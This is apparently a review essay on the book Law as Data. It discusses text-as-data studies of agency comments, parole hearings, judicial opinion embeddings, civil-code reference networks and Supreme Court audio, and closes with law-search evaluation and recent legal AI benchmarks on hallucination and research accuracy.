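Livermore and colleagues describe two problems agencies face in using the comments they receive. The haystack problem is finding the few comments with real substance, and the forest problem is seeing the themes that run through all of them. The researchers tested a simple tool for the first problem and a topic model for the second on comments about the Clean Power Plan, the Environmental Protection Agency's proposal to limit greenhouse gases from power stations. Both were useful but imperfect. Agencies have good reason to adopt the simple tool, since courts already expect them to answer substantive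 comments, but very little incentive to adopt the topic model.

Later work on comments has returned to human coding. Judge-Lord (2022) started from 10,894 hand-coded comments and extended the codes to 41 million using simple searches and matching of repeated text. The codes record which organisation mobilised a comment and how far the final policy moved in the direction that organisation wanted. These measures are much closer than a sentiment score to what political scientists want to know.

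Parole hearings pose a different problem, because researchers have to extract the facts they need from conversation. *A Computational Analysis of California Parole Suitability Hearings* (chapter 8), by Laqueur and Venancio, uses software to analyse the transcripts of more than 8,000 hearings, all those held from 2011 to 2014. When the chapter was written, more than 35,000 people in California were serving life sentences with the possibility of parole. The state makes the transcripts public, and because Laqueur and Venancio had the full set, they avoided the usual worry about which documents a court chose to publish. But the transcripts omit the commissioners' private deliberations, and the board also sees written files, such as a psychological risk assessment.

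Hong's Stanford dissertation, *Project Recon* (2023), expanded the approach to 35,105 hearings from 2007 to 2019, about five million pages. Hong extracted data from the dialogue, then used regression, a method for relating outcomes to several factors at once.

### Opinions as points in space

A document embedding gives each document a position, so that documents with similar language are close together. *Case Vectors*, chapter 11, applies this idea to every case from 1887 to 2013 in the US Supreme Court and the federal circuit courts, the appeals courts one level below it. This account is based on Ash and Chen's June 2018 manuscript.

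Ash and Chen first removed web formatting and citations from the opinions. They then used Doc2Vec, a program that starts by giving each opinion a random vector, or list of numbers. It predicts a word in the opinion from that vector and the neighbouring words. After each guess, it adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right word more likely. Because similar vectors help predict similar words, opinions that use similar words end up with similar vectors.

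Ash and Chen used Doc2Vec to represent each opinion as 200 numbers. They capped the vocabulary at 100,000 words, excluded documents of fewer than 40 words and ran through the corpus five times. They chose the "bag-of-words" version of Doc2Vec, which discards most information about word order. The individual numbers have no plain meaning, unlike word counts or topic shares.

Ash and Chen then used the opinion vectors to build a vector for each judge. They scaled every opinion's vector to length one, subtracted the average vector of a comparison group, such as all opinions from the same year, and averaged the results for each judge.

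Suppose vectors have two numbers instead of 200, and a judge wrote two opinions in one year. The opinions' vectors are (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), and the average for all opinions that year is (0.6, 0.6). Subtracting the average leaves (0.2, 0.0) and (0.0, 0.2). The judge's vector is the average of those two, (0.1, 0.1). It represents how the judge's language differed from the average that year.

Without the subtraction, two judges could look alike just because both sat in the 1920s. Ash and Chen usually subtracted averages for narrower groups, such as opinions from the same court, on the same topic and in the same year. They hoped the remainder would mostly reflect ideology. The averages also weight every opinion equally, so a short routine decision counts as much as a landmark. Ash and Chen suggest weighting by length or later citations instead.

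They plotted the results using t-SNE, which reduces many dimensions to two while keeping neighbouring points together as far as possible. They coloured the points by a different characteristic in each plot.

| Characteristic | Points in the plot | Averages subtracted | Visible pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court | Judges | Topic and year | Courts separate well |
| Decade | Each court in each year | Court and topic | Steady movement over time |
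| Legal topic (seven categories) | Each topic in each year | Judge and year | Topics separate |
| Judge's birth decade | Judges | Court, topic and year | Generations separate |
| Judge's party | Judges | Court, topic and year | None |
| Judge's law school | Judges | Court, topic and year | None |

The result for generations is the most surprising and needs checking. According to the manuscript's text, the subtraction included the year, which would rule out a simple time trend, but the label inside the plot lists only court and topic. If the year averages were not subtracted, judges born in the 1910s would separate from judges born in the 1950s simply because they wrote decades earlier.

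Ash and Chen also used the angle between two vectors to measure how similar they are. The score, called cosine similarity, is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. Some of the scores make sense. The Supreme Court's closest match is the D.C. Circuit, at 0.846, and both courts handle many disputes about the federal government. The Eleventh Circuit scores 0.713 with the Fifth, which it split from.

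The scores for Supreme Court justices are much less convincing. Clarence Thomas and Antonin Scalia, both conservatives, score 0.958, but Thomas scores slightly higher with the liberal Ruth Bader Ginsburg, at 0.961. This may be partly because Ash and Chen subtracted averages for topic and year here, but not for court. All the justices would then share whatever distinguishes Supreme Court opinions from the far more numerous circuit opinions, which would raise all their scores. Ash and Chen themselves point to the small number of opinions each justice writes, and conclude that the vectors "do not seem to encode similarities" between justices very well.

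Ash and Chen got a better result with Richard Posner, a circuit judge famous for using economics in his opinions. His nearest neighbour, with a score of 0.663, was Frank Easterbrook, who is known for the same thing. They also find reasons for several other names on the list of thirty, including Stephen Breyer in 23rd place, who had published an article on economic reasoning. The match with Easterbrook is a real success for the method. The explanation for Breyer is weaker, because any list of thirty prominent judges will include someone who has written about economics.

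### The missing party clusters

Ash and Chen offer two explanations for the random scatter of Democrats and Republicans in the plot. Judicial language may not be very political, or their vectors may be too crude to capture its political content. The plot doesn't show which explanation is right, or even that the vectors lack a partisan signal.

An invented example shows why. Each judge has 200 numbers that vary independently, with a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 1. Party affects only one of them, which averages +1 for Republicans and −1 for Democrats. Two judges from the same party are then about 20.0 units apart, and two from opposite parties about 20.1. A plot based on those distances looks random, but anyone who knew which number to look at could guess a judge's party correctly 84 per cent of the time.

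A better test would use the vectors to predict the party of judges left out of the training data. Leaving out only some of each judge's opinions would not be enough, because the model could learn to recognise individual writers and match them to their parties.

In chapter 14, *Detecting Ideology in Judicial Language*, Dumas asks whether a judge's writing predicts the judge's party. Earlier research looked mostly at votes and found, for instance, that Democratic judges are more likely to side with criminal defendants and with plaintiffs who sue corporations. Dumas points out that a vote settles who wins, while the written opinion shapes how later courts interpret the law. Party could therefore influence votes without affecting how judges discuss precedent, so even a convincing study that found no sign of party in the language would not contradict the research on votes.

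Several of Ash and Chen's choices could also have removed a real signal. They deleted citations, though they acknowledge that a judge's choice of precedents is a major expression of ideology. Their bag-of-words model misses phrases. If only Republicans wrote on some topic in one court and year, subtracting the average for that topic, court and year would remove any Republican language they shared.

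More elaborate embeddings did not solve the problem. In related work, Ash and Chen used a model that represents groups of judges directly. They found that differences between Republican and Democratic judges could reverse when they changed the number of dimensions or the size of the vocabulary, so these differences are not yet reliable evidence about the judges.

Their preferred remedy is to train a model on decisions as well as language. The model would receive the lower court's ruling, information about the appeals court and a vector for the judge, and would predict the judge's ruling, wording and citations. Judges who treated similar cases similarly would end up with similar vectors. The model is still a proposal, and would need the careful design discussed earlier before anyone used it to say what a different judge would have done.

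Newer work suggests that judges' ideology does show in their writing, at least on the Supreme Court. Truscott and Romano (2025) built a measure of ideology from the text of justices' opinions, without using their votes or known preferences, and found that it correlates strongly with established measures. The Court has only nine justices at a time, so the correlation rests on few people, and it may not hold for the circuit judges who make up most of Ash and Chen's corpus. In their 2026 essay *Text and Judicial Ideology*, Truscott and Romano connect the growing interest in such measures to large language models.

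For lower courts, one rival approach relies on expert opinion. Cope's *Expert Based Measure of Judicial Ideology* reports that this approach predicted the outcomes of several thousand appellate decisions more accurately than existing measures did. Chen returns to embeddings, or vector representations, of judicial texts in *Mapping the Geometry of Law Using Natural Language Processing* (2024), written with Bhupatiraju and Venkataramanan. *Measuring Judicial Sentiment* (2021), which Ash also worked on, found that circuit court opinions expressing more sentiment are more likely to be cited in later cases.

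### Cross-references in civil codes

A civil code is a statute that sets out most of a country's private law in numbered articles, which often refer to one another. In chapter 12, *Reference Networks and Civil Codes*, Badawi and Dari-Mattiacci propose ignoring nearly all the words in each code, turning its references into a network, and measuring how similar the networks are.

The aim is to find a better way to sort countries into legal families. Economists have often used crude categories, such as which empire colonised a country, to study whether a legal tradition affects economic development. A network comparison could instead show that one code is somewhat closer to the French model than another. It could also test whether countries with the same coloniser have similar codes.

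*The Italian Civil Code Network Analysis* (La Cava, Simeri and Tagarelli, 2021) uses four articles to illustrate how references can measure an article's centrality. Article 1 refers to Article 4, Article 2 to Article 3, and Article 3 to Article 4. Article 4 is more central than Article 1 because it receives two references and Article 1 receives none. La Cava and colleagues had to extract the references from plain text because the Italian code had no hyperlinks or index to work from. The code contains 3,225 articles, including variants and later insertions.

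The network records that one provision refers to another, but not the purpose of the reference. "As defined in Article 4" and "except where Article 4 applies" are recorded as the same kind of link. A difference between two networks may therefore reflect drafting habits as much as ideas about law. A project description on Digging into Data notes that the French Civil Code has fewer internal references than the German one, which is a century younger, and attributes this to a French ideal of deductive reasoning. That may be right, but two codes are a small sample, and the counts alone can't rule out a difference in drafting habits.

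### Attorneys' voices

Transcripts leave out how lawyers sound. In chapter 13, *Attorney Voice and the U.S. Supreme Court*, Chen, Halberstam and colleagues (2018) used recordings from 1946 to 2014 and found that audio features of lawyers' introductory statements improved the best existing models for predicting the Court's decisions. They inferred characteristics of the voices using a 15-year sample that people had labelled.

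Lawyers at the Supreme Court open with the same sentence, "Mr. Chief Justice, (and) may it please the Court?" A related study, *Covering*, by Chen, Halberstam and Yu, used that sentence from 1,901 oral arguments between 1998 and 2012, so listeners heard different speakers say the same words. In the published version, male lawyers for the petitioner, the side asking the Court to overturn a decision, were 7 percentage points more likely to win if listeners rated their voices below the median for masculinity.

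This measurement is a listener's impression. As in the eviction example, the 7 points may reflect only which lawyers get the stronger cases.

Transcripts preserve some of what happens between speakers, even without the sound. *Let Me Just Interrupt You* examines nearly four decades of Supreme Court oral arguments and finds that justices interrupt female advocates more often than male ones, and that the effect of gender "dwarfs other influences" on interruptions.

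## The law search test and the book's reception

Most chapters of *Law as Data* use text to study what courts, lawyers and legislatures do. In the last chapter, the editors consider how to judge a machine that attempts part of a lawyer's work, finding the law that bears on a question.

### Imitating people and beating them

*The Law Search Turing Test*, by Livermore and Rockmore, starts from the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A machine passes if a person conversing with it can't tell whether it is a computer or another human. Turing adapted the idea from a party game in which a player passed notes to someone hidden and tried to work out that person's gender. Livermore and Rockmore thought Google's telephone assistant had recently done something similar, though only for booking appointments.

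They contrast imitation with what one of them calls "Terminator tests", in which a machine must beat people. Programs have done this at checkers, chess, the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, Go and poker. The games demand different abilities, since a poker program must handle bluffing and a quiz program must understand ordinary language. AlphaZero, from the AI company DeepMind, learned Go only by playing against itself, and expert players called its style "alien".

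A machine can therefore do very well on one kind of test and badly on the other. AlphaZero's strange moves would show that it was a machine in an imitation game, but they win, and the rules of Go determine who has won. Law search has no such rules for judging a result, so if a machine returns a case that no lawyer would have cited, somebody has to decide whether it has found something valuable or made a mistake.

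On the UVA Law podcast, Livermore explains the appeal of the task. Students arrive at law school unable to find the relevant law and learn how as part of their training. He imagines giving a machine a legal memo that describes a client's problem but contains no law, and getting back all the relevant authorities. The lawyer would keep the useful ones, revise the memo and try again. After several rounds, it would be almost impossible to separate the person's contribution from the machine's.

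### Relevance as a prediction

Testing such a machine first requires a definition of relevance. *Modeling law search as prediction* (Dadgostari, Guim and colleagues, 2020), which both editors co-wrote, defines a document as relevant to a legal question when the "dominant legal community" understands it as containing information that bears on the question. Someone searching for law is therefore predicting what other lawyers and judges will accept as relevant.

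The idea comes from Oliver Wendell Holmes, the American judge who in 1897 defined law as prophecies of what courts will do. Dadgostari and colleagues apply it to the materials that courts will examine. They add that a document becomes less relevant if the usual search methods are unlikely to find it, because other lawyers won't find it either. They use the term "convergence" for searchers settling on the same sources, and they expect less of it in a legal system with more documents and more of it where lawyers share search habits or where missing a source has serious consequences. In *Law Search In The Age Of The Algorithm* (2021), Livermore, Beling and colleagues build a general theory of law search on the same account of relevance.

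The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that Holmes's focus on prediction leaves out the viewpoint of people who follow the law because they think they should. A judge who asks which precedents govern a case is not trying to forecast what she will cite. Other philosophers hold that nobody can say what the law is without some moral reasoning. Dadgostari and colleagues reply that they study legal practice from outside, as an economist or historian might, and concede that their theory can't identify the "truly" relevant authority.

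That is a good reply for research into how lawyers search, but it is less satisfying for a tool that lawyers will use. A lawyer wants to know which cases the judge will find persuasive, but she also wants to find the favourable statute that everyone else has overlooked.

### Three algorithms and seven students

Dadgostari and colleagues tested their account on 9,575 US Supreme Court decisions from 1946 to 2005. They removed the citations from an opinion and had a program guess them from the topics in the remaining text. To do this, they built a network of opinions with three equally weighted kinds of link: similarity of topic, citations from an opinion, and citations to it. Two opinions are close if someone following links at random would easily get from one to the other.

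They compared three ways of searching this network. The proximity algorithm returns the opinions nearest to the starting document. It does poorly when a document raises several issues, because the results may all concern the same one. The covering algorithm collects some cases on one issue, then goes back and looks for cases on another, using settings the researchers chose in advance. The adaptive algorithm learns from examples when to move on. During training it earns one point for suggesting a case the court cited and loses a tenth of a point for any other suggestion.

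Seven law students then provided a human comparison. For each of the same ten Supreme Court cases, every student found ten similar cases, using any search tool and any definition of "similar". They were told not to discuss their methods. Each student produced 100 results, and the researchers counted how many each pair of students had in common.

| Searcher | Cases the court cited, per ten suggestions | Average overlap with a student's 100 results |
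|---|---|---|
| Proximity algorithm | 1.3 | 6 |
| Covering algorithm | 1.6 | 9 |
| Adaptive algorithm | 1.9 | 17 |
| Law students | not tested | 27 to 38 |

The students' overlap with one another suggests that a law search algorithm should pass a Turing test if its results agree with a student's about as often as another student's do. The adaptive algorithm did not reach that level. Its average overlap with the students was 17, compared with 27 for the student who agreed least with the others. Dadgostari and colleagues still found its performance surprisingly good and thought later versions might reach the human range. The students had the advantage of reading the source opinions with their citations, while the algorithms had only the opinions' word frequencies.

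But an overlap score rewards the machine for agreeing with the students. If it replaced one of its ten suggestions, a case that four students chose, with a better case that none of them found, its score would fall. The students' task was also less demanding than a practising lawyer's, since finding similar cases is easier than finding the authority that settles a client's problem.

### Language models and commercial tools

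*Language Model Interpretability and Empirical Legal Studies* (Livermore, Herron and Rockmore, 2024) compared large language models with older methods on three tasks. As Chau and Livermore summarise the results, OpenAI's GPT-4 was much better than a topic-model classifier at sorting cases into administrative, bankruptcy, civil and criminal law. At law search, GPT-4 and two other language models did somewhat worse than an algorithm that combined topics with citations. On the third task, finding where innovative legal language originates, both the old and new methods indicated that it tends to develop in the lower courts.

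The researchers recommended combining the approaches "for the time being", partly because people can interpret the simpler models more easily. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its weaker performance at law search is dated, but the point about interpretation doesn't depend on which model performed better.

Choi (2024), in *How to Use Large Language Models for Empirical Legal Research*, found that GPT-4 performed about as well as law students at a simple classification of Supreme Court opinions, which is encouraging for researchers who want to replace hand-coding. But search involves harder judgments. For example, identifying controlling precedents, the earlier decisions a court must follow, usually takes considerable expertise, according to *Tasks and Roles in Legal AI* (2025).

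Commercial suppliers had meanwhile begun selling research tools built on language models, which tend to produce false or invented material, known as hallucinations. Some promised citations free of them. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested these claims in *Hallucination-Free?*, a preregistered study, meaning that they fixed their plan before collecting results. The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated between 17 and 33 per cent of the time, though they did better than GPT-4 used as a general chatbot.

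These figures also describe the products available at the time, but newer models are not automatically safer. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), an overview of such evaluations, describes a test of citation checking in which hallucination rates did not fall steadily from one generation of models to the next. It also describes a study in which law professors generally preferred AI answers about contract law to answers from other professors. This resembles a Terminator test, but the overview doubts that preferences are a good measure of reliability. Readers may prefer a clear and persuasive answer even if it cites a case that doesn't exist.

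### Beating lawyers and still failing

In October 2025, Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, compared AI products with lawyers on legal research questions. Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that the AI products were at least as accurate as the lawyers. A year later, the company published a benchmark on which the best model gave a fully correct answer to fewer than half the questions. Much of the difference comes from what the evaluators required.

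In the later study, *Legal Research Bench* (2026), Drozdov, Chen and colleagues had 15 practising attorneys write and review 413 questions about US law. Each question took about four hours of attorney time and came with a reference answer, a list of sources and a checklist averaging nine items. A response passed only if it met every item and its citations were verified. The models worked as agents, choosing their own steps. They had up to three hours per question and could search the web and a case-law database, read what they found and return to it before answering.

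One published question concerns a Virginia haulage firm that leased two refrigerated trailers. The compressors failed, the manufacturer went bankrupt, and the lease requires the firm to keep paying whatever happens. The issues are whether the firm may stop paying and whether the leasing company is responsible for the defects. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 cited eight valid authorities but failed because it missed one item on the checklist. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, met every item but failed because it cited no authorities.

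Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest overall, passing 42.9 per cent of the questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 40.0 per cent, too close to rank the two reliably, and the weakest of the 13 models passed 12.6 per cent. With partial credit, the scores ranged from 68 to 86 per cent. A strict checklist produces such a gap because missing any one item fails the whole question. For example, a hypothetical model with a 90 per cent chance of meeting each of nine independent items would meet all nine only 39 per cent of the time.

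But about 41 per cent of the failures included a mistake on one of the most heavily weighted items, which cover matters such as the central legal conclusion. The models passed 20.4 per cent of the questions that required them to reconcile several authorities or conflicting ones, compared with 29.9 per cent of the rest. A search engine can return two conflicting cases, and the lawyer then works out which one governs.

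Drozdov and colleagues give no score for lawyers answering the same questions, so 42.9 per cent doesn't show that the models were worse than people. The earlier Vals AI (2025) report suggests that lawyers might also struggle with the strict rule. On a question covering all 50 states, both the lawyers and ChatGPT gave substantively correct and complete answers without authoritative sources. The 13 models in the newer study came out between February and June 2026, and stronger models have since replaced the leaders.

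The benchmark does offer good evidence for one of Chau and Livermore's suggestions, which was to let a language model query a separate law search model and use the results in its reply. When Drozdov and colleagues took away the search tools, Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 42.9 to 8.7 per cent, and the average model lost 22.5 points. The experiment used ordinary web and case-law search, so it can't show whether the editors' own algorithm would help more. More searching did not guarantee success. Kimi K2.6 averaged 112 tool calls per question, compared with 29 for Claude Opus 4.8, but passed only 15.5 per cent.

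Livermore had predicted on the podcast that, for the foreseeable future, AI would need people to define narrow tasks for it. That forecast looks too cautious, because agents can plan their own research on an open-ended question and sometimes get the answer entirely right.

### When the experts miss a statute

An answer key written by people can also be wrong. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested three tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance in the US states. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means finding documents first and having a language model answer from them. The answer key came from a survey that US Department of Labor attorneys spend more than six months compiling each year. Two tools were commercial. The third, STARA, is a research system that keeps track of a statute's structure, adds relevant definitions and cross-references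 to each provision, and then has a language model judge whether the provision answers the question.

| Tool | Accuracy | "Yes" answers that were right | True "yes" answers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| STARA, after correcting the answer key | 92% | 94% | 89% |

Westlaw's tool found nearly every law on the Department's list, but half the laws it reported were not on the list. Lexis had the opposite problem and missed most of the laws on it. The researchers had to fit the background to each question into 300 characters for Westlaw, while Lexis accepted 5,000, so the comparison partly reflects those limits.

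Some of STARA's apparent mistakes turned out to be the Department's. One question was which states have programmes, or laws authorising them, that let unemployed people keep their benefits while starting a business. The Department listed ten states. STARA found nine of those and five more, including Maryland and Vermont, which have active programmes. After checking such cases, Afane and colleagues raised their estimate of its accuracy to 92 per cent. They checked only STARA's apparent errors in this way, so 83 per cent is still the fair figure to compare with the commercial tools' scores. Some of the researchers had helped to build STARA.

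The missing programmes are a problem for the view that the legal community settles relevance. If relevance depends partly on what lawyers are likely to find, a statute becomes less relevant when a team of federal attorneys overlooks it, even though it could help an unemployed person in Maryland. Dadgostari and colleagues have a partial answer, since any lawyer shown the statute would presumably agree that it bears on the question. But then the test should measure what lawyers would accept after seeing the machine's results, not how much those results overlap with the lawyers' own searches.

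Search tools may also change the community whose judgment they predict. Dadgostari and colleagues note that an information system can steer searchers towards the same documents. If most lawyers rely on one tool, the cases it returns will appear in their briefs, judges will cite them, and the tool will look accurate when tested against those citations. Alexander's worry about prediction software feeding on its own effects applies here too. The editors' chapter cites research on a similar concern, that search rankings could influence elections.

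### Reviews, surveys and later use

Frank Fagan, then an associate professor of law at EDHEC Business School in France, reviewed the book in *Natural Language Processing for Lawyers and Judges*, published in the *Michigan Law Review* in April 2021.

Much of the effort to organise the field since then has come from people connected with the book. Livermore and Jens Frankenreiter, who contributed to two of its chapters, published the survey *Computational Methods in Legal Analysis* in 2020. Chau and Livermore's 2024 survey goes further and makes "law-as-data" one of its two main headings. The research under that heading covers very different subjects. One study found that longer state constitutions constrain later legislatures more effectively. Another used word embeddings to examine whether eighteenth-century English speakers understood "commerce" as people do now.

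The heading groups this work conveniently, but it is weak evidence of the book's influence. One study under it, an analysis of topics in congressional speeches, appeared in 2010, nine years before the book. One of the book's editors also co-wrote the survey, so it isn't evidence that outsiders have adopted his vocabulary.

Chau and Livermore also stretch the term to cover large language models, because these learn from text that includes legal documents and reproduce patterns in it. This reasonably describes how the models work, but it fits less well with the book's practice of analysing a defined corpus. Someone who counts words in Supreme Court opinions knows which opinions they counted, whereas OpenAI did not disclose all of ChatGPT's training sources, as Chau and Livermore acknowledge.

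Plan, an outsider, engages directly with the book's idea of data in her 2024 critique. Legal AI benchmarks have a looser connection to the book. Livermore and Rockmore were among many co-authors on LegalBench, a 2023 collection of 162 tasks for testing language models' legal reasoning. Chau and Livermore list its six categories, which include spotting issues, recalling rules and applying them, but not searching for law. Drozdov and colleagues cite LegalBench as earlier work in their 2026 benchmark, but cite neither *Law as Data* nor the editors' papers on law search.
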